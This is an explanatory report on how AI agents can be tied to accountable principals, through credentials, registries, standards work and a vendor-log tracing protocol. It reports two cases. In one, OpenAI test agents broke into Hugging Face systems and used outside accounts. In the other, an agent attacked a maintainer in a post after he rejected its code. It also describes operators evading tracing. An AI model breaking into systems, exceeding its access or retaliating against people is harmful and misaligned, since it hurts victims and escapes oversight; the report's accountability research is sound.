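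This works well if the pump maker already has an account with the supplier. The supplier knows its customer, and the token adds evidence of what the customer allowed. It works less well between strangers. *Cross-Org Agent Delegation* (2026), a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, notes that two organisations generally have no existing agreement that covers such a request. Chan and colleagues add that an OAuth token cannot link an agent's activity across different counterparties. This makes it harder to investigate an agent that cheats several suppliers, but it protects honest buyers from tracking.

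Verifiable credentials work better between strangers. The holder keeps the credential and shows it to whoever asks, much as a driver shows a licence. The holder often uses a decentralised identifier, which it creates from its own public key instead of getting it from a company. The supplier has to trust the issuer but needs no agreement with the pump maker.

A credential can also support selective disclosure, which lets the holder show some facts and hide others. In one common method, the issuer adds a long random number to each fact, hashes each combination and signs the list of hashes. To reveal only its country, the pump maker sends the signed list, the country and the country's random number. The supplier hashes the country and its number together and checks that the result is on the list. It can't test guesses about the pump maker's name, because it doesn't have the random number for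 the name. Two suppliers that compared their signed lists could still tell that they had the same customer. More elaborate methods avoid this by producing a fresh proof each time.

A registry stores the link between an agent and its user in one place. In *SAGA* (2025), a user registers an agent with a provider, signs the agent's keys and network details, and sets a policy for who may contact it. The provider helps other agents communicate securely with the registered agent. This ties the agent to a user account and a particular device, but the account identifies a legal person only if the provider checked who opened it. Other registries mainly describe software. The draft *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026) would have Web Bot Auth users publish cards listing an agent's identity, purpose, expected request rate and keys.

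| Design | What it proves | To whom | Does it lead to the principal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web Bot Auth | Somebody with a key published at a certain web address signed the request | Any website the agent visits | Usually only to the company that runs the software |
| OAuth token | An account holder allowed the software to do certain things | The service that accepts the token | Yes, if the principal holds the account and somebody has verified it |
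| Verifiable credential | An issuer vouches for certain facts about the holder of a key | Anyone who trusts the issuer | Yes, if the issuer checked a legal person, though the name can stay hidden |
| Registry such as SAGA | A user registered this agent and its keys | Others who use the registry | As far as the registry checked its users |

### How many agents identify themselves

At the end of 2025, few agents used even the simplest of these schemes. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 prominent agents, including chat assistants, browser agents and office automation tools. Seven published stable identifiers and network address ranges that websites could use to recognise them. Only one, ChatGPT Agent, signed its requests. For 21 of the 30, the index found no documented practice of disclosing by default that the agent was an AI.

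These figures come from public documents and correspondence with the developers, not from tests of what the agents did. All the companies had four weeks to correct their entries, but only four sent substantive comments, so some agents may identify themselves even though their developers haven't documented it. The sample also excludes single-purpose agents, which would include many purchasing agents. Even so, the count probably overstates how well the industry identifies principals, because a shop that recognises ChatGPT Agent knows it is dealing with OpenAI's software but not which customer sent it.

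Reid and colleagues report that Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had more than 1.5 million agents, for which security researchers could establish only about 17,000 human principals. They take this as evidence of fabricated identities. Some of the humans may have run many agents, which isn't dishonest in itself, but anyone who took the number of accounts for the number of people would have been badly wrong.

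### Standards work in December 2026

None of this work has yet produced a finished standard for showing strangers whose agent they are dealing with. Web Bot Auth is the furthest along of the new schemes for websites. An IETF working group has adopted it, but the September version is still a draft that expires in March 2027 unless the group replaces it.

Other engineers treat an agent as a workload, a running program that needs its own identity. The IETF has a working group on this called WIMSE. According to the IETF's notes, the group's draft on workload credentials was in its last round of comments in July 2026, with hopes of finishing before the November meeting. *AI Identity* (2026) reports that the payments company Block already runs workload identity combined with OAuth in production.

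The OAuth and WIMSE groups held a joint session at the November meeting, IETF 127 in San Francisco. Flanagan, who attended, writes that engineers have often failed to distinguish a piece of software from a running instance of it. If the pump maker's agent starts a second agent to compare prices, a supplier might need to know which product it is dealing with, which instance, or only what that instance is allowed to do. OAuth's existing identifiers were not designed with this question in mind.

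Another session was about keeping records that persist across a chain of agents. In May, *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026) had requested an IETF session to set up a working group. The proposed records would show who started an action, under what authority, and how permissions changed along the way. Existing logs and authorisation systems each capture part of this, but there is no common way to join the parts across companies. The IETF declined the request on 6 July. The engineers published a revised architecture in September, and AUDIT got its session in San Francisco.

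The American standards agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is at an earlier stage. In February it published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), and asked for comments by 2 April. It received more than 600 formal responses, according to the conference organiser Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. NIST has released a summary of them, but its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still asks for help in deciding the project's scope and whether a demonstration would be useful. (The page uses "SI", for "Super Intelligence", where most people would write "AI".)

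NIST mainly focuses on helping organisations control their own agents. That would help the pump maker prove which of its agents placed an order, but a supplier that has never dealt with the pump maker also needs an issuer that both trust.

### Failures that better engineering can fix

Reid and colleagues call it a "principal attribution failure" when investigators know which agent was at fault but cannot connect it to an accountable principal. They give three causes: agents share credentials, an agent serves several principals without recording which one each task was for, or the identity system never properly linked the agent to a principal. They are writing about agents within one organisation, where they think mature standards can already close all three gaps.

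Shared credentials are the easiest scheme to understand. Many people give an agent their own password, so the service cannot tell the agent from its user, and the user can later dispute having made a purchase. In *Back to the Future*, NIST's Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo recommend that every agent get its own identifier and credentials, tied to whoever operates it. A company can require this of its staff, but it is harder to require of consumers, who choose their own agents and will keep sharing passwords if the secure method is more trouble.

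For an unpaid supplier, the harm depends on who shares the account. If twenty employees of the pump maker and their agents all use one login, the pump maker may struggle to find out who ordered the motor controllers, but the supplier still knows whom to bill. If the procurement service uses one login for hundreds of customers, the supplier cannot tell which one was buying.

An agent with valid credentials can still serve several principals. Suppose the procurement service's agent combines the pump maker's order with one from a compressor maker to get a discount. The supplier would need a separate signed record for each buyer's share. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026) reviews research that has produced permission records of this sort for assistants that involve more than one person. Two problems it lists as unsolved are conflicts among principals and keeping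 a record of authority intact through to the final action. If the head of purchasing says yes and the finance director says no, software can record both answers, but the company has to decide which one counts.

Chains of agents cause a different problem. The pump maker's agent might ask a sourcing agent to find motor controllers, and the sourcing agent might ask a third agent to place the order. Each should be able to pass on only part of the authority it received. The supplier often can't check this from an ordinary token alone, so it has to trust that the token's issuer enforced the limit. Chan and colleagues note that an OAuth token also cannot link the third agent to the agent that created it.

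Signing each step would help. Say the pump maker authorises its agent to spend $50,000, the agent authorises a sourcing agent to spend $40,000, and the sourcing agent then tries to authorise $45,000. A supplier that received all three signed delegations could see that the last exceeded the $40,000 limit and reject the order. *RAILS* (2026), a proposed system for settling disputes between agents, makes each handover a new obligation that both the delegating and the receiving agent must sign. An agent's record would then reflect its choice of helpers as well as its own work. But a supplier who can read the whole chain also learns which other firms the pump maker uses.

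An operator can also copy an agent and its key any number of times, and *AI Identity* notes that cryptography cannot distinguish the copies. This doesn't change who owes the money, but it can let the copies together exceed a spending limit. If the delegation allows $50,000 in total and three copies each order $40,000 from a different supplier, every supplier sees a valid order within the limit and the pump maker owes $120,000. The pump maker could give each copy its own key and a smaller limit, or run a service that keeps a running total and approves each purchase, as a card issuer does.

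A thief with a stolen key can also produce valid signatures. Stolen tokens are easier to deal with, because a proof-of-possession token works only with a private key, so a thief who copies just the token cannot use it. If the thief gets the key too, the key's owner has to warn everyone who might rely on it, and Web Bot Auth has no way to do this. The owner can remove the key from its published list, but a website that saved the list earlier may keep accepting the key until it fetches a new copy, which could take a day with the draft's sample list.

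Credentials that expire within minutes limit the damage from theft, though Reid and colleagues warn that constant renewal works poorly for long-running agents. Engineers cannot decide who pays for what the thief orders before the credential expires. Under the American statute on electronic transactions, the pump maker could argue that the order was not its act, and the supplier would reply that it had checked everything it could. Card networks have rules for such losses, and trade between agents would need similar rules.

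### Straw principals and operators who stay out

All the remedies described so far assume that the principal wants the system to work. Reid and colleagues explicitly exclude principals who break the rules they have agreed to.

A straw principal is a real, named person who fronts for whoever is responsible. Suppose a swindler pays a student $200 to pass an identity check and hand over his keys. The swindler's agent then orders $40,000 of motor controllers in the student's name. The student exists, his delegation is genuine, the agent's signature is valid and nobody has revoked anything. Better cryptography wouldn't help because nothing was forged.

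As with Booth and Kelly, the supplier can sue the student, and can also sue the swindler as his undisclosed principal if it can prove what the two arranged. But Booth apparently had the means to pay, while the swindler chose the student partly because the student had nothing to lose.

A guarantor would do better than an identity check, since it would look at the student's income and refuse to cover $40,000. Banks face a similar problem with companies, and commonly have to ask who ultimately owns or controls one as well as who signed the form. Issuers of agent credentials could do the same. Reid and colleagues suggest allowing each human at most one root credential, which would be the source of all their agents' credentials. This would not stop the first fraud, but the swindler would have to recruit a new student after each one. Penalties for lending out an identity would probably deter more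 students than any technical measure.

Other operators will never enrol. Meunier and Major designed their protocol for honest clients that want websites to recognise them, and they accept that an agent can abandon one web address and start again at another. They caution that a missing signature is not evidence of anything, because most requests are unsigned and many come from people. A supplier can still refuse to give credit without a signature, but an ordinary online shop that refused all unsigned visitors would turn away most of its customers.

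In April 2026, a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) group that develops digital credentials heard a proposal for identifying agents and recording what their users had delegated to them. But the group was enforcing a simpler rule on its own mailing list, where it banned agents so that every message came from an identifiable individual, according to the W3C's *CCG Atlantic* minutes (2026).

Some operators might be willing to enrol but have no issuer to enrol with. A company can issue credentials to agents on its own platform, but it has little reason to vouch for an agent that someone runs at home. Reid and colleagues compare this to the early days of secure websites. Let's Encrypt, a free and automated issuer, made website certificates nearly universal. No equivalent exists for agents, but Reid and colleagues suggest that a standards body might set one up with government money.

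Vouching for legal persons is harder than the comparison with Let's Encrypt suggests. Let's Encrypt checks only that an applicant controls a web domain, which a computer can do in seconds for almost nothing. An issuer for legal persons would have to examine documents, catch forgeries and answer for its mistakes. Governments and banks already do this work, so it may make more sense to build on their checks than to start a new issuer.

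### Two proposals from late 2026

In *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026) propose a scheme without a central authority. Their October proposal has four layers, called ABCD. An algorithmic fingerprint identifies the model by its hash, and a behavioural fingerprint tests whether the agent still performs as before. A cryptographic identity gives the agent a decentralised identifier, and a delegation ties its actions to a human principal for a limited time.

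The first two layers are meant to catch an operator who registers a respectable model and then secretly swaps in a malicious one. Ramil and colleagues show that a scheme that relies on an outside issuer to certify the model could miss the swap, because an attacker who compromised the issuer could have it certify the replacement.

An agent's algorithmic fingerprint has little to do with who pays for motor controllers. Nearly all the agents that Staufer and colleagues examined ran on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so the pump maker and its main competitor may well have agents with the same fingerprint. A buyer using a genuine model can also refuse to pay.

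The delegation layer is more useful, but it relies on whatever identity the human already has. Ramil and colleagues would accept an existing login or a simple decentralised identifier. Anyone can create such an identifier without showing a document, so a supplier might have cryptographic proof that an agent acts for the holder of a key and still not know whom to sue. The proposal also has principals put up collateral for their agents' actions, which may be the most valuable part for a supplier.

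*Law at the Speed of AI*, from November, begins with the law instead. Existing protocols can show that an agent had technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for the agent or whether anyone validly granted the authority it used. A token may prove that somebody logged in to the pump maker's account and approved the order, but that person could be an intern with no authority to place it.

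The proposed Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA) would have an independent registry that connects each AI system to one or more identified legal persons. Each registry entry would come with "smart legal instruments", which are contracts and other legal documents that software can evaluate before each action. These instruments could also take account of the legislation and court decisions in force at the time. The pump maker's instrument might require a director's approval for orders above $25,000, and the software would have to confirm that approval before ordering.

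A numerical limit is easy for software to evaluate, but many legal questions are not, such as whether a supplier's reliance was reasonable or whether a purchase was ordinary for that kind of business. A court might later disagree with the software's answer, and the parties would again have to argue about authority. Someone would also have to update the registry when a director resigns. Legislators could make the registry more useful by letting suppliers rely on an entry even when it is out of date, as buyers of land can often rely on a land register. The pump maker would then have a strong reason to keep its entry accurate.

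A straw principal could pass AULA's checks if the registry checked only documents. *Law at the Speed of AI* argues that organisations should deal with operators who don't register by admitting only registered agents, and it discusses making registration a condition of taking part in the economy. Mandatory registration would take legislation, and probably cooperation between countries. The paper also lists participants outside the framework as a limit of its design, and warns that unregistered agents able to copy themselves could help destabilise the economy.

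## Tracing an agent that did not identify itself

Most AI agents carry no credential, and an operator who plans to cause trouble has little reason to get one. Anyone trying to identify the person or firm behind such an agent has to work backwards from what it did. In 2026, a technology company and a volunteer programmer both had to try this.

### A week to find OpenAI

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. In July 2026, AI agents broke into part of its computer systems. The company recorded more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions and used AI to reconstruct the timeline in hours. But when it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, it still did not know who was responsible, or whether the agents used a commercial vendor's model or one that anybody can download. It reported the break-in to the police.

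The agents belonged to OpenAI, which had been testing its models' hacking abilities and had meant to keep them off the internet. OpenAI's later technical report dates the break-in to 11–13 July. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attacker had reached any of OpenAI's data.

Two days later, a security alert led OpenAI's staff to investigate odd activity on their own systems. They did not yet connect it with Hugging Face. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account on another company's service. They warned Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of them after the break-in. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the storage account and the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI announced its responsibility the next day.

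It therefore took a week after the break-in ended to connect it to OpenAI, even though both companies had security teams working on their own parts of the problem. The server name was a useful clue, but neither company states in its account when Hugging Face noticed it. The name would also have been weak evidence by itself, because an intruder could have been misusing OpenAI's server.

This case was unusually easy because OpenAI was the principal, the operator and the model vendor. It therefore held all the missing records, and it came forward once it understood them. In an update to its public statement, OpenAI (2026) also reported that the agents had used accounts on four other services and that it was notifying the services' owners. Some of those owners might otherwise never have found out. If an OpenAI customer had been running the agents, the customer would have held much of the evidence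 and might have kept quiet.

Identifying OpenAI as the responsible party did not settle what it owed. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, but it was unclear whether his company would withdraw its police complaint.

### An operator who stayed anonymous

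Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a free software library for drawing charts. In February 2026 he rejected a code change from MJ Rathbun, the account of an AI agent running on OpenClaw, because the project wants humans to be involved in every contribution. In response, the agent published a post of about 1,100 words attacking him.

The agent's website described it as an AI, so Shambaugh knew that somebody had set it up, but not who. In agency law terms, the principal was unidentified. Shambaugh complained of "zero traceability" a few days later in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*.

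Shambaugh and a reader analysed the agent's activity on GitHub, the code-sharing website. The agent had worked for 59 hours without a real break and published the attack about eight hours in. This was good evidence that software was doing the work, but it did not show whose software it was. Shambaugh then asked the owner to come forward, anonymously if they preferred. To prove they controlled the agent, they could send him a code and then post it from one of the agent's accounts.

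The operator left the agent running for six days after the attack before coming forward. They called the project a social experiment and said they had not told the agent to attack anyone. Shambaugh thought it 75 percent likely that the agent had acted without instructions, though he described the operator as "anonymous and unverifiable". The operator had given the agent its own accounts and switched between models from several vendors, so no single vendor saw everything it did.

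Shambaugh found some clues to where the operator lived but did not publish them, because he didn't want to start a witch hunt. He asked the operator to shut the agent down, and the agent soon stopped posting on GitHub. He still did not know the operator's name on 9 March, when he gave the interview in Weiss's *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*.

### From an account to a person

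In that interview, Shambaugh described how he might find the operator. He could subpoena GitHub's records to get an email address, then subpoena Google to find out who had opened the email account. That might lead to a person, or to another company with its own records.

In the United States, someone who does not know whom to sue can file a case against "John Doe" and ask the judge for permission to demand records from companies that may know who it is. The account holder is often warned and can oppose the demand anonymously. If the case is about something the person wrote, many courts also want the plaintiff to show that the claim is sound before they allow the writer to be identified. In *Dendrite International v. Doe* (2001), a New Jersey appeals court refused to let a software company identify someone who had criticised it on a Yahoo message board, because the company had not shown that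 the posts harmed it.

Shambaugh would struggle to meet this test, since he told Weiss he did not consider the post libellous. A supplier with a signed order, proof of delivery and an unpaid $40,000 bill would have a much stronger case. A court has less reason to protect a buyer's anonymity when the buyer uses it to avoid paying.

English courts can order an innocent company to identify a wrongdoer. The orders are named after Norwich Pharmacal, which owned the patent on a chemical and knew that other people were importing it illegally, but not who they were. Customs officials had the importers' names. In 1973 the House of Lords held that anyone who becomes mixed up in another person's wrongdoing, even innocently, must help the victim by identifying the wrongdoer. A model vendor whose customer used an agent for fraud would be in a similar position to the customs officials. The victim normally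 has to pay the vendor's costs as well as its own.

These costs add up because each order may lead only to the next company. If the supplier needs three orders, and each takes a lawyer ten hours at $400 an hour, the supplier will spend $12,000 before suing anybody. The last company may also have deleted its records by the time the order arrives. Shambaugh thinks the courts are too slow if they need a couple of years to deal with one person, because that person could be running many agents.

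Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) accept in *Who Owns This Agent?* that the police and the courts can handle individual cases in this way. They doubt that investigators could handle thousands, because each case needs its own inquiry across several organisations. They compare this to the American government's database of software flaws, whose staff processed nearly 42,000 entries in 2025, 45 percent more than in any earlier year, and still fell further behind.

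Anyone seeking a court order also needs a lead to follow. Shambaugh could name a GitHub account, but a supplier may have only some emails from a disposable address. The vendor that hosts the agent's model probably has records of those emails and the account that paid for the model. But the supplier does not know which vendor that is, and the vendor does not know which customer's sessions to search.

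### Giving the vendor something to search for

Chocron and colleagues propose a way to connect the two sides. Suppose an unknown agent keeps sending suppliers sham orders for motor controllers. Their protocol would work like this:

1. A supplier reports the agent to an authorised body, such as the police or the abuse team of an online platform.
2. The authorised body arranges for the next reply to the agent to contain something distinctive, such as the reference code RMA-7T4Q19. It notes when the agent reads the reply.
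3. It sends the code to each participating model vendor, along with a narrow window of time around that moment.
4. Each vendor searches what its customers' software sent to its models during the window. If the agent passed the supplier's reply to a model, the code should be there.
5. The vendor looks up the account behind any match. It can then warn or suspend the customer, preserve the evidence, or give the account details to the authorised body for an investigation or court case.

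The vendor does the search itself, so the police do not read unrelated customers' messages. Honest users do not have to register their agents beforehand. If the authorised body cannot contact the agent, it can leave the signal somewhere it expects the agent to go, such as a web page. If the agent does not go there, it never reads the signal and the search finds nothing.

An exact code is easy to search for but easily lost, because an agent's software may summarise an email before passing it on or mishear a code during a phone call. Chocron and colleagues therefore also use signals that depend on meaning, such as the caller's mood or the way a web page is organised. A single signal of this kind is not enough to identify anyone, since many callers are angry, so the authorised body secretly picks a random combination. In the tests on conversations, it chose five from a list of thirty writing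 habits, which allows 142,506 combinations. The vendor then looks for sessions with, say, at least three of the five.

This could help even a supplier that suspected nothing when it took the order. Chocron and colleagues would accept any long enough piece of text as a signal if it is unique within the search window. The order number in the supplier's confirmation email might therefore work, if the vendor still had the logs when the bill went unpaid.

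### How well the search worked

Chocron and colleagues tested three kinds of agent. For the first, which held conversations, they generated 200,000 artificial conversations of twelve messages each. For the second, which collected information from web pages, they put signals into 10,000 real pages. The third attempted fifteen security puzzles on specially built websites.

When the operator was not trying to avoid detection, the search found every exact code placed in a conversation or in a response from one of the puzzle websites. When software extracted the text of ordinary web pages, it sometimes dropped the codes, though less often from visible text than from hidden parts of the page.

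Signals based on meaning gave these results, with five signals in each marked session:

| Type of agent | Signals needed for a match | Marked sessions found | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 1.5% |
| Web pages | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 10.6% |
| Security puzzles | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 3.6% |

If 10,000 innocent conversations were active during the search window, an error rate of 1.5 percent would produce about 150 false matches alongside the one the police wanted. The 10.6 percent rate for web pages would produce more than 1,000. The vendor can rank the matches by how many signals each contains, but it should not suspend a customer, let alone give the police a name, because of one match.

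Chocron and colleagues reduced false matches to 0.20 percent, or about 20 in 10,000, by putting nine signals in each conversation and requiring six for a match, but this stricter search found only 79.0 percent of the marked conversations. The police could also send the agent a second combination later. If errors were independent and all 150 innocent customers were still active, only about two would match again. But the errors might not be independent, because a customer whose conversations happened to resemble the first combination might also have conversations that resemble the second.

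Chocron and colleagues also tested operators who knew about the tracing and tried to resist it. In one test with five signals, the search still found 93.9 percent of marked web pages and 71.4 percent of marked puzzle sessions, but only 19.2 percent of marked conversations. In a similar test with nine signals, it found 84.7 percent of the conversations. Resisting also made the agents less useful. In separate runs, they solved fewer than half as many security puzzles when their operators resisted.

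The results are promising, but no vendor searched its real customer logs. The conversations were artificial, and the false-match rate for the puzzles came from only 150 sessions. The marked web pages and puzzle sessions were also longer than the unmarked ones, so the software had more text in which to find the signals. Chocron and colleagues say this may have raised their detection rates.

The cost of a search to a large vendor is similarly hard to estimate. In tests on collections of 2,000 to 13,000 web sessions, the time needed to search for exact codes grew in proportion to the number of sessions. Searches were about twice as fast when the text was in the form that models process. A large vendor might have millions of sessions to search, though it could divide the work among many computers. Searching for meaning takes more work, because a small AI model has to examine every session in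 the window. Vendors already run similar checks to catch dangerous requests, so they may be able to afford this.

### Where the trail can end

The protocol does not cover people who run a model on their own computers, because no vendor has a log of what the agent read. Chocron and colleagues expect most capable agents to keep using vendors, since operators want the best models without the trouble of hosting them. They point out that even state-sponsored hackers have used commercial models. This is a good argument for difficult tasks, but emailing a supplier to order motor controllers does not require the best model.

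Vendors also have to keep their logs. If a vendor deleted them after thirty days, the record of the supplier's order could disappear on the day payment was due. Keeping every customer's messages for a year would help more victims, but it would also expose many more messages to thieves and curious officials.

The vendors also have to cooperate. The protocol depends on them to search honestly, keep requests secret from the operator and turn away people with no legitimate reason to ask. A vendor in another country may ignore the request. MJ Rathbun's operator used several vendors. Tracing might still have worked, because one match can be enough, but the police would have had to ask every vendor the operator might have used, and a vendor with a match would have had to cooperate.

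Even a perfect search ends at an account, which may not carry the principal's real name. The account may belong to a procurement service, in which case the supplier would have to ask that service for the buyer's name. Or a swindler may have opened it with a stolen card or through a straw principal. A vendor can still stop the agent by suspending the account, which may be what a victim of harassment needs most, but a supplier that wants its $40,000 needs a person or a company to sue.

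The supplier may not even be able to start the search. Chocron and colleagues would let only authorised bodies make requests, so that people can't use the protocol to spy on one another. The police may not be interested in an unpaid bill, so the supplier would need a separate procedure for ordinary debts, as it would with identity escrow.

### What naming the principal in advance would have changed

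Hugging Face could have contacted OpenAI days earlier if the agents had carried OpenAI's name. But OpenAI had not meant them to contact anyone outside the company, so it had no reason to give them credentials for that. A law requiring agents to name their principals to counterparties would probably not have helped. A search of vendor logs might have, because Hugging Face had detailed records of what the agents did on its systems. However, OpenAI would have had to search the logs of its own research as well as those of its customers' accounts, since no customer was running these agents.

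Naming would have been more useful in the matplotlib case. MJ Rathbun's operator was willing to label the agent as an AI and might have registered it if GitHub had required it. GitHub could then have told the operator to deal with the agent, and a court could have obtained the name if Shambaugh had a legal claim. GitHub would not have needed to tell Shambaugh the name at the start. He had asked for a way to trace agents to their owners, and he kept his own clues private because he worried about what others might do with them.

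A supplier that can refuse to ship without a name or a guarantee is better protected by doing so than by relying on tracing. Refusing protects less against an agent that can do harm without a contract. For example, Shambaugh refused to deal with the agent MJ Rathbun, and it attacked him for refusing.
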